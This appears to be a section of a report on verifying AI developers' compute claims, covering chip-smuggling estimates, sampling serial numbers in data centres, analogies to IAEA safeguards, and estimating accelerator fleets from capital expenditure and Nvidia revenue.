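Checking against the total number of accelerators in the world is far too imprecise to test a single developer. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. That implies a total of about 20 million, so the 20,000 undisclosed H100s in the earlier example would be 0.1% of it.

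Sales are also uncertain, because manufacturers rarely publish chip counts. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing revenue by average prices. This gives 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025, compared with the 3 million implied by Nvidia's own disclosure. The difference of 460,000 GPUs is equivalent to more than 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's count of the older Hopper chips is about 300,000 higher than Nvidia's, which offsets part of this difference.

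Analysts also don't know who owns everything Nvidia has sold. Roughly a quarter of the compute it has sold belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't break down in detail, probably mostly smaller cloud companies. A lot of hardware could be hidden in that share. At the end of 2025, xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of Nvidia's sales since 2022, so a quarter would be between 4 and 5 million H100-equivalents.

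### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The world tally is too inaccurate for analysts to estimate smuggling by subtracting every known owner's chips from total sales, so Epoch AI built its estimate from reports of smuggling. It estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into mainland China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even 1.6 million is well below the number of chips with no identified owner, and the double-counting of Oracle's chips was by itself a larger error than the central estimate.

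Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. The share of smuggling that comes to light is unknown, so Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, and its median estimate was about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000.

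The two results are close, but the inputs behind the second are very uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that a seller might handle from 204 to 12,000 chips a year, following work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. A later estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from CNAS's figure, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

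In the December indictment, prosecutors connect the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations, which Epoch AI had listed in April as separate cases of about 141,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents. Together they made up almost 90% of the total in its table of diversion cases. If some of the same servers are behind both, Epoch AI has counted them twice, which inflates its total. New cases would raise the total. In October, IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) reported the arrest of a California company owner on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers, equal to about 8,600 H100s at $35,000 each.

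Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is over 200 times the 1,300 H100s that could reach the EU threshold in 90 days at 16-bit peak. An auditor checking a developer that might have used smuggled chips also can't use world sales figures to place any of those chips with that developer.

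## Counting accelerators on site and sampling serial numbers

Purchase orders, asset registers and suppliers' lists can all agree and still be wrong about what is in the building, so an auditor has to inspect the chips on site. Inspecting every chip is impractical in a fleet of 100,000, but a random sample of about a hundred is often enough to tell whether a large share is missing.

### Testing in both directions

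In a book-to-floor test, the auditor picks chips from the fixed-asset register and looks for them on site. This reveals recorded chips that aren't there, perhaps because the company sold them, moved them or never received them. Such entries make the compute ceiling too high, so the test helps to expose inflated claims. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed was similar but used import records instead of the register.

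In a floor-to-book test, the auditor picks chips on site and looks for them in the register. This finds chips that the company never recorded, whose omission makes the compute ceiling calculated from the register too low. The test suits a developer's claim that no run exceeded a threshold. A claim of a specific figure for one run needs both this test and the reverse, book-to-floor test.

The floor sample mustn't come from the company's own list of racks, because that list may leave out the same equipment as the register. A better method is to walk through the site, number every rack and draw numbers at random. Building plans help make sure the walk covers everything. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest borrowing nuclear inspectors' practice of comparing a building with its declared design to check for hidden rooms.

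Both tests need a current list of serial numbers, which governments often lack. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the US Commerce Department's export records show total past shipments, not what is on site now. The department's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, except at overseas data centres with its special authorisation. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company hand over its serial numbers, a rack map and its receiving logs before the visit. A visit can be worthwhile even without a list, because it may reveal that the building is far too small for the chips that should be there.

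### What identifies a chip

An auditor who finds a server in the right place still has to confirm that it contains the right chips. Of the four common ways to identify them, the quickest are the easiest to fake.

| What the auditor reads | What a match shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the server's chassis | A box with the expected label is in the rack | The label may belong to other equipment, or the chips may be missing |
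| Serial number on the board | A board with the expected number is in the server | The number may be a forgery, or the chip may not work |
| Identity reported by the chip through software | Something answered with the expected model and number | The company's software may have altered the answer |
| Cryptographic identity | A chip with the right secret key answered just now | The chip may be elsewhere, or someone may have copied the key |

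The software check is the easiest way to cover a whole fleet, since one command can list every chip in a cluster. Its weakness is that the list passes through computers the company controls.

A cryptographic check avoids this problem. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and keeps a record of the matching public key. The auditor sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the auditor checks the signature against the public key. A signature recorded during an earlier check would fail because the number is new each time. The auditor should disconnect the server from outside networks first, or the answer could come from a chip in another building.

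Even this check isn't conclusive. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most such attacks damage the chip, though, so an inspector who examines it closely has a good chance of noticing. Baker and colleagues also note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

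The US prosecution of three people connected with the server maker Super Micro is evidence that people can deceive inspectors who only look at the equipment. However, the company's co-founder denies the charges, and Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports only one defendant's guilty plea. Inspectors can counter such deception by testing that the sampled units work and checking their identity electronically. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number, then confirming with a cryptographic check of a powered-on chip. A short calculation would also help to confirm the model, because an H100 should get close to 800 trillion operations per second in 16-bit matrix multiplication, which the downgraded H20 cannot do.

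The auditor can also ask the company to send sampled chips to a neutral place for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them, so that they have little time to retrieve chips kept elsewhere. They argue the burden would be small because data centres already replace failed chips. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year, which would be 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000. Returning 91 chips once would add a fifth to that, but doing so every quarter would add 364 a year. That is no longer a small burden, so on-site tests are probably better for routine checks.

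A chip's reply time can also set an upper limit on its distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. Avellar and Grunewald report a working prototype for the H100 and say that Nvidia is developing its own version. The method could help show that a chip is in the right country, but it can't show which building it is in.

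### How many chips to check

Suppose a register lists N chips and d of them are missing. If the auditor picks one at random, the chance that it is missing is d/N, and the chance that it is present is 1 − d/N. The chance that n independent picks are all present is (1 − d/N)^n, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − d/N)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs:

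n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − d/N)

If 1% of the chips are missing, this gives 299 draws. If 0.1% are missing, it gives 2,995. When the missing fraction is small, 3 divided by that fraction is a good approximation of the number of draws.

The number of draws depends on the fraction of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. To detect a 1% shortfall with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 299 draws whether the fleet has 100,000 chips or a million. This number is slightly too high for small fleets because it assumes the auditor can draw the same chip twice. If 10 chips are missing out of 1,000, an auditor who never repeats a draw needs 258.

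Sampling is a bad way to detect one missing chip, because the auditor would have to check 95% of the fleet to have a 95% chance of discovering that it is missing.

If an auditor draws 299 chips from the register and none is missing, the auditor can rule out a shortfall of 1% or more with 95% confidence. This means that if at least 1% of the chips were missing, a sample of this size would include a missing one at least 95% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the register is correct.

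Real registers contain innocent mistakes. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 91 has a 60% chance of including at least one of them. It would therefore be unreasonable to fail the company for any error, but the auditor shouldn't ignore errors either. If one of the 91 chips is missing and nobody can explain why, the auditor can no longer rule out a shortfall of up to about 5%. To allow for one unexplained chip and still rule out a shortfall of 3.25%, the auditor would need 145 draws instead of 91.

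### Choosing the sample size from the compute threshold

Missing chips matter only if there are enough of them to do a training run that would change the verdict. The auditor should therefore start from the compute threshold and calculate how many chips would be needed to reach it.

At 40% utilisation, about 3,250 H100s can do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is 3.25% of a fleet of 100,000, so 91 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them if they are missing. The missing chips might run faster than this, however, in which case fewer would be enough and the auditor would need a larger sample. For the same fleet, the required draws are:

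| What the missing chips could do in 90 days | 16 bits, 40% utilisation | 16 bits, at peak | 8 bits, at peak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 91 | 229 | 460 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 8 | 22 | 45 |

An auditor who wants the sample to be as conservative as a compute ceiling that assumes peak throughput should draw 460 serial numbers, which is still less than half a percent of the fleet.

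A clean sample can show that the chips are where the company says they are, so that the auditor can ask for logs of the work they did. If 3,250 chips have gone elsewhere, this site's logs won't cover their current work. Even a clean sample can't confirm that a developer this large kept every run below 10^25 FLOP.

For a small developer, the check depends on the gap between the number of chips recorded and the number needed to exceed the threshold. Suppose a register lists 500 H100s and the developer claims that no run exceeded 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Exceeding that would take about 650 chips running at peak 8-bit throughput, so at least 150 would have to be missing from the register. If all 650 were on site, 23% would be unrecorded, and a random sample of 12 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those. With so few chips, though, it would be better to count them all.

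The number of draws needed also depends on the time between visits. If the auditor comes only once a year, about 800 missing H100s at 40% utilisation could reach the threshold between visits. Finding one of them takes 373 draws, almost the same as the 364 from four quarterly visits of 91. Quarterly visits are preferable because they would usually find the problem sooner. Shavit similarly finds that using fewer chips for longer improves a developer's chance of avoiding detection by less than 5%, because inspectors have more opportunities to find each chip.

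In a mixed fleet, the auditor should give faster chips a higher chance of selection. Suppose a company has 50,000 H100s and 50,000 GB200s, and each GB200 does the work of 2.5 H100s. About 1,300 missing GB200s could then do the work of 3,250 H100s. If every chip is equally likely to be selected, the auditor needs 229 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Making each GB200 2.5 times as likely to be drawn as an H100 cuts this to 160. Financial auditors often sample invoices the same way, giving a $1 million invoice ten times the chance of a $100,000 one.

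### Drawing whole racks

Chips usually leave a data centre in whole servers or racks, so if an auditor finds one chip in place, its neighbours are very likely there too. Checking every chip in a few racks therefore adds little information, although it means opening fewer doors than spreading the checks across more racks.

Suppose the 100,000 H100s are in 3,125 racks of 32, and 102 whole racks are missing. An auditor who picks three racks at random and checks all 96 chips in them has less than a 10% chance of picking a missing rack. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor has to pick about 91 racks, and checking all 32 chips in each rack instead of one makes almost no difference.

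Checking a few racks completely works better if someone has taken single chips from many servers. If one chip were missing from every rack, a full count of any rack would reveal it. The auditor doesn't know in advance which pattern to expect, so a sensible compromise is to choose at least 91 racks at random, test one chip in each, and open a few of them for a full count.

Newer racks make sampling harder because each contains so much computing power. About 18 racks of 72 GB200s could do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A fleet of 100,000 GB200s fills about 1,389 racks, so the auditor would have to visit 212 of them for a 95% chance of finding a gap. That is 15% of the racks, compared with 3% for the H100s.

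At that point, it may be easier to count every rack and use the sample only to confirm what is inside them. If the auditor can enter every room, a full count can find 18 extra or missing racks without statistics.

### Counting every site at the same time

The sample sizes above work only if every chip in the fleet has a chance of selection. If the auditor makes all 91 draws at one site and the missing chips are supposed to be at another, the auditor has no chance of discovering that they are missing. A random sample from the whole register will usually include chips at several sites, and the auditor should check them all on the same day if possible.

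If the auditor counts two sites on different days, the company could present the same chips at both. Suppose its register lists 50,000 H100s at each of two data centres, but 3,250 are missing from the second. If the auditor counts the first on Monday and the second on Thursday, the company could move 3,250 chips from the first to the second on Tuesday, and both counts would come to 50,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, lists this kind of borrowing in its safeguards glossary as a way to hide the diversion of nuclear material.

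Serial numbers help only if the auditor also checks the location in the register, because the borrowed chips have genuine numbers that are listed at another site. The company might say it forgot to update their location, which would be believable because ordinary equipment registers often list the wrong one.

Several precautions make borrowing harder:

- The auditor takes a copy of the register before drawing the sample, so that nobody can change it afterwards.

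- The company stops moving equipment between sites until the count is over and lists anything already on a truck.

- Staff at each site learn which serial numbers to produce only when the inspectors arrive.

An IAEA arrangement serves a similar purpose to the copied register. Operators of some nuclear plants send updates on their activities to a secure electronic mailbox, in some cases every day. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can then compare the site with what the operator had already declared.

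Sending a team to every site at once is expensive. Avellar and Grunewald describe a cheaper option, in which an employee carries a camera through the data centre while a remote auditor says where to go and which servers to open. The auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a particular code, to make a recorded or AI-generated video harder to use. They rate this as less effective than a visit. It would be reasonable to use it for small sites on the day inspectors count accelerators in person at the large ones.

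### How nuclear inspectors count items

Nuclear inspectors have faced many of the same problems for decades, and they also base how thoroughly they check on the amount that matters. The IAEA calls this a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The equivalent amount for accelerators is the 3,250 H100s.

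The glossary also covers how quickly someone could use the missing material. Turning plutonium into finished weapon components would take about 7 to 10 days if it starts as metal and one to three months if it is in spent reactor fuel. Inspectors need to visit more often where the time is shorter. A 90-day training run allows quarterly visits, but a developer with 13,000 missing H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in less than a month at ordinary utilisation.

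Nuclear inspections sometimes accept less than a 95% chance of detection. The IAEA's example for fresh reactor fuel combines an item count with checks that have a 50% chance of detecting a missing item or similar large defect. If 3,250 of 100,000 H100s were missing, 21 random draws would give a 50% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. Four such visits in a year would raise that chance to 94% if the chips stayed missing all year. A 50% risk of detection on each visit might also be enough to discourage a company with a lot to lose.

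One way accelerators are easier to verify than nuclear material is that auditors don't have to estimate how much of a chip is present. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, explains that counting can find a missing nuclear item but not one from which someone has removed some of the material. To detect that, inspectors weigh items and measure their radiation, with an uncertainty of 1% to 10%, and send samples to a laboratory to find smaller discrepancies. The nearest equivalent for accelerators is a server with some GPUs missing or replaced by a weaker model, which an auditor can find by opening the server and running a test.

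Nuclear inspections also show the risk of missing sites that inspectors don't visit. Avellar and Grunewald say that the IAEA's early focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency responded by checking whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. In a data centre, checking a sample of register entries against the hardware tests whether the register is correct. A floor-to-book test can find omissions in the rooms the auditor enters, but finding an undisclosed site requires other evidence, such as suppliers' shipment lists.

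### Shavit's proposal for a chip registry

Chips missing from a company's books could still appear on a list kept by someone else. Shavit proposed an international directory of who owns each advanced AI chip. Monitoring would begin at the factories, since fewer than two dozen worldwide could make the required type of chip in 2023. Each company that handled a chip would then be responsible for it until the next one took over. The directory would list the final owner's name next to the chip's unique number, and owners would have to report resales and damage.

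Inspectors would then pick chips from the directory at random and ask to see them. A developer that had left a cluster out of its own register would risk being caught, because the missing chips would still be in the directory. Random checks would also discourage owners from reselling chips without reporting the sale.

Shavit's inspections do more than count. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and inspectors would compare these fingerprints with the developer's account of its training runs. A sampled chip is useful as evidence only if it saved a fingerprint during the run in question, so the sample has to be slightly larger. When inspections happen as often as a run of that length could finish, Shavit's formula becomes:

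n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × d/N)

Here p is the chance of detection the inspectors want, and q is the chance that a chip used in the run saved a fingerprint. If chips save one every ten days on average and the run lasts 30 days, q is 95%, so the inspectors need about 5% more draws.

For a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a 30-day run of almost 10^25 FLOP. Detecting a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would take only 60 inspections a year. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation.

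Shavit also estimated how many inspections this would take worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The assumed stock is equivalent to 30 million H100s, which was generous in 2023 but is not far above the roughly 20 million implied by Epoch AI's figures for April 2026. The estimate will soon be too low if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP.

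Treating the world's chips as one fleet helps auditors detect companies working together. If five developers each contributed 650 H100s from their own fleets of 100,000, an auditor making 91 draws at only one of them would have a 45% chance of finding a chip that took part. Making 91 draws at each of the five would raise the chance to about 95%.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a large training run needs so many chips that inspectors wouldn't have to check every one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could set up a chip registry in less than a year. It also suggests registering data centres that draw more than about one megawatt, even if they don't contain AI chips yet, which would give inspectors a list of places to look.

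The main obstacle is the chips already in use. Shavit acknowledged that governments might be unable to find many of the hundreds of thousands sold by 2023, and companies have since bought millions more. A registry started today would provide good evidence about new chips but would depend on owners' declarations for most old ones. The fingerprints would take longer to introduce because they require new firmware and methods for checking training records that researchers haven't yet shown to be secure.

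### Baker and colleagues' layers of verification

Baker and colleagues start from the assumption that any one method may fail. They describe six largely independent layers of verification for an international agreement on AI:

- Security features built into the chips

- Devices that record data passing between chips

- Sensors that measure power use and other physical signals

- Whistleblower programmes

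- Interviews with staff

- National intelligence

On-site sampling is part of the two layers that use external devices. Inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, to make sure nobody was assembling them into a secret cluster. Companies with only a few chips could be exempt. Baker and colleagues consider financial audits only a supplement because people can forge documents, though they think forgery would be harder if employees could report it safely.

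Checking a developer's compute claims involves several smaller problems, including whether the developer has accounted for all the work done in known data centres and whether it has hidden other data centres. A developer that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to get it caught, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest check.

Suppose an auditor with a limited budget has a 95% chance of finding missing chips at known sites through random sampling, but only a 20% chance of discovering a secret site. Raising the 95% to 99% would take 140 draws instead of 91 and would not help find the secret site. The auditor would do better to spend the extra time checking suppliers' lists and power contracts and interviewing the people who install the servers.

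## Estimating accelerator numbers from published capital expenditure

Outsiders often can't see a company's asset register or visit its data centres, so they have only its annual and quarterly reports. These give capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, but rarely the number of chips. Outsiders can estimate that number from what the company spent or from what the chip maker sold.

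### Starting from the buyer's spending

The direct method is:

number of accelerators = capital expenditure × share spent on AI servers × share of that going to accelerators ÷ price per accelerator

"AI servers" here includes the networking equipment that connects them. Companies rarely publish either share, so both have to be estimated as ranges. Meta is a good example because it gets most of its AI computing from Nvidia chips. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was $72 billion.

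| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share spent on AI servers | 30% | 46% | 70% |
| Share of that going to accelerators | 70% | 77% | 85% |
| Price per accelerator | $45,000 | $36,700 | $30,000 |
| **Accelerators bought in 2025** | **336,000** | **695,000** | **1.43 million** |

These ranges are rough judgements. Epoch AI estimates that about 30% of Microsoft's and Meta's capital expenditure went to Nvidia in 2024, which makes 30% a sensible minimum for the first factor. The maximum comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which estimates that processors and other IT equipment account for 70% of AI infrastructure costs. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) cites this estimate. Meta also spends on things other than AI, so its true share is probably well below 70%.

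For the second factor, Epoch AI cites a parts breakdown in which an eight-GPU H100 server sells for about 38% more than its GPUs alone, so the GPUs account for about 72% of the price. The prices are a blend of those for the H100s and Blackwells on sale in 2025.

The low and high results assume that all three factors are at their extremes together, which is unlikely. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the result is about 430,000 to 1.12 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the first factor. If Meta disclosed that it had spent 46% on AI servers, the range would narrow to about 550,000 to 870,000.

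This covers one year's purchases. To estimate the whole fleet, the outsider has to add the chips bought in earlier years and subtract those the company has retired. The number retired depends on the chips' useful life.

### Matching the price to the spending

Published prices for the same chip differ partly because they cover different equipment. The middle column below gives Epoch AI's ranges for what Nvidia earns per GPU, excluding networking. The last column gives reported prices for complete servers or racks.

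| Chip | Nvidia's revenue per GPU | Server or rack price per GPU |
|---|---:|---:|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000 (2020 list price) |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | about $34,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | about $24,000 for the largest buyers |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $44,000–49,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $51,000–55,000 (reported for Apple) |

In the middle case for Meta, $33.1 billion goes to AI servers, including $25.5 billion for the accelerators in them. Dividing $25.5 billion by the chip price of $36,700 gives 695,000 accelerators, and dividing $33.1 billion by a rack price of $47,000 per accelerator gives 705,000. Dividing $25.5 billion by the rack price gives only 543,000, because the rack price includes servers and networking, which the $25.5 billion already excludes.

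An outsider who needs only an upper limit on the number of accelerators can skip estimating both shares and assume that the company spent every dollar on accelerators at the lowest plausible price. Suppose a company has spent $200 million on equipment since it began, rents nothing, and says it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. At $33,000 each, the money would buy about 6,100 GB200s, which could do at most 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 8 bits in 90 days. The claimed figure is more than four times that maximum, however the company actually divided its spending.

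Ruling out a large training run from a company's capital expenditure is much harder. About 257 GB200s running at peak 8-bit throughput could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At $33,000 each, they would cost $8.5 million, and few companies that publish accounts have spent less than that.

### Starting from the seller's revenue

The other method begins with the chip maker's accounts:

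number of accelerators = chip revenue × customer's share ÷ average price × discount adjustment

It works best for Nvidia, which separates its data-centre revenue into computing and networking.

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Computing only |
|---|---:|---:|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
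| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. To estimate its purchases in the year to January 2025, an outsider can start with Nvidia's $102.3 billion of computing revenue and subtract about 13% for the China-market H20, which American cloud companies have no reason to buy. That leaves $89 billion, and 21% of it is $18.7 billion. At an average of $28,200 per GPU, Microsoft would have bought about 663,000. This estimate treats every GPU as an H100, although around $11 billion of that year's revenue came from Blackwells, which cost more.

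The average price is slightly too high for Microsoft, because the largest buyers get a discount. Suppose the full price is P, large buyers pay a fraction d less, and they buy a fraction h of all the chips. The average price is then:

h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

A large buyer pays P(1 − d). Dividing the average price by this gives the number of chips it gets for each one that the average price would imply:

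(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

Epoch AI sets h at about 50% and d at 5% to 10%, basing d on SemiAnalysis's report of how much less the largest companies pay for servers than smaller cloud companies do. The factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.03, with a 5% discount, and 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06, with a 10% discount. The adjustment therefore raises the estimate for Microsoft by 3% to 6%, to between 680,000 and 700,000. If large buyers bought every chip, h would be 1 and the factor would also be 1, since the average price would already include the discount.

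Uncertainty about the average price matters much more. Epoch AI's range for an H100 in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, and using the low end instead of the high end raises the estimated number of chips by 28%.

The price and the revenue must also be consistent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI added up Nvidia's quarterly revenue from the same chips and got about $126 billion. Dividing that by $25,000 would give about 5 million GPUs, a million more than Huang's figure. Epoch AI used somewhat higher prices, partly because some of the revenue comes from complete servers, and its model gives 4.3 million.

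### Nvidia's revenue by customer

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its customers' shares of revenue. Its regulatory filings give percentages for its largest customers without naming them, but many of these customers are server makers that resell the equipment. Its comments on quarterly results are more useful because they seem to describe the companies that end up with the chips.

For most of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia put the share from "hyperscalers", the largest data-centre operators, at slightly over 50%, and this group also included Meta. The reported share barely changed, but the later figure covers five companies instead of four, so the share from the original four fell.

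For individual companies, Epoch AI started with estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg's figures were shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips, so Epoch AI divided them by 88%, the data-centre share of the total. For example, Microsoft's 19% of total revenue became about 21% of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then adjusted the shares for 2025 to fit both Nvidia's statements and the buyers' capital expenditure.

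| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Capital expenditure, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | about $110 billion |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% | $72 billion |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% | highest of the five |
| Google | 8% | about 9% | about $90 billion |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | about $35 billion (year to November) |

Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from 11% to 13% because 11% was no longer consistent with Meta's capital expenditure. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was roughly $195 billion in the year to January 2026. An 11% share would be $21 billion, or 30% of Meta's capital expenditure, so the proportion of Meta's budget going to Nvidia would have fallen since 2024, even though the budget was growing quickly and AI was presumably the main reason. At 13%, Meta would have spent $25 billion on Nvidia equipment,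 or 35% of its budget, which continues the earlier upward trend.

This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence. Epoch AI also made a rough estimate directly from capital expenditure, which gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Meta could have spent more of its 2025 budget on buildings for later years, or on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Using 13% instead of 11% raises the estimate of Meta's purchases by 18%, so the choice between them matters more than the discount adjustment.

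The two methods give compatible results for Meta. Meta accounted for 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue from February to October 2025, or $14.4 billion. At $36,700 per GPU, that would buy about 390,000 GPUs, or 525,000 annualized, which is towards the low end of the direct method's range of 430,000 to 1.12 million. The direct method should give a higher number because it also covers AMD's chips and Meta's own.

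Oracle's capital expenditure was about half of Meta's, which would suggest a share of 6%. Epoch AI raised this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings and has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure goes on equipment. Epoch AI checked this estimate against the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI. A share of 7–8% means Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2025, and Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September. Half of the purchases could plausibly have gone to Oracle's largest project.

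### Amazon's warehouses and Google's own chips

The direct method works badly for Amazon, which has the highest capital expenditure of the five but spends a large minority of it on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. If 30% of a $100 billion budget went to warehouses, an estimate that ignored them would overstate the number of chips by 43%. Amazon also buys its own Trainium chips, so even the data-centre part of its budget is a poor basis for estimating its purchases from Nvidia.

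Estimating Google's TPU count has a similar problem. Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and bought roughly 2 million, at a little over $6,000 each. Dividing that spending by the $36,700 unit price used for Meta would miss about five-sixths of them.

Although Google spent about $18 billion more than Meta in 2025, analysts think Google bought less from Nvidia. Epoch AI finds this believable because the servers, networking and buildings for TPUs cost several times as much as the chips, which could easily account for the difference. But Google's budget is also consistent with a fairly wide range of Nvidia purchases. The best evidence that Google and Amazon kept buying Nvidia chips is their reported Blackwell orders of at least $10 billion each, though not all of those went ahead as planned. Ten billion dollars is about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025.

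### How much the large cloud companies own

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) adds these purchases to its estimates for other chips and concludes that the five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google owns the most, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total. Its TPUs account for almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

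These totals include the hardware the companies rent out. Epoch AI also warns that the ranges are easy to misread when comparing two companies. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, the estimates for Microsoft and Meta would both rise, so their ranges could overlap even if Microsoft almost certainly has more Nvidia chips. Comparing their shares of Nvidia's revenue is a better way to tell which company has more.

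An earlier Epoch AI estimate had wide ranges because less information was available. It covered sales from early 2022 to mid-2024, assumed that every chip sold from 2023 onwards was an H100, and used a price range of $20,000 to $40,000. The price range alone makes the estimated number of H100s vary by a factor of two, and the customers' shares add further uncertainty.

### CoreWeave's disclosures

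The cloud company CoreWeave is the best-documented case because it published both chip counts and power capacity before its stock market listing. An outsider can use those figures to work out how much power each chip needs, then estimate later chip counts from power capacity alone.

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
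| 2025 | about 497,000 (estimate) | 850 MW |

In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. This is close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculates from the specifications of an H100 server, so nearly all the new chips were probably H100s or H200s, which draw the same power. The 2022 figures give only 588 watts per GPU, because CoreWeave then had many smaller chips. An outsider who applied the 2022 ratio to CoreWeave's total capacity in 2024 would have estimated 612,000 GPUs instead of 250,000.

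CoreWeave published its power capacity for each quarter of 2025 but no chip counts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a delay. It shortened the assumed delay from about three months early in the year to five weeks by the end, because CoreWeave was adding capacity so fast that a longer delay would have meant billions of dollars of chips in storage. Epoch AI then divided the added power by the watts for each chip type and estimated about 247,000 new GPUs, with a 90% range of 237,000 to 258,000. It estimated the whole fleet at about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100-equivalents.

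Epoch AI then checked whether a fleet of that size would earn what CoreWeave earned. It assumed that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, that customers rent 80% of the capacity, and that new chips come into service steadily through each quarter. These assumptions give revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

The match is good evidence that the fleet wasn't half or twice the estimated size. It can't confirm the number to within 10%, because Epoch AI also had to assume the rental prices and that customers rented 80% of the capacity. If they rented 90%, a fleet about a ninth smaller would earn the same amount.

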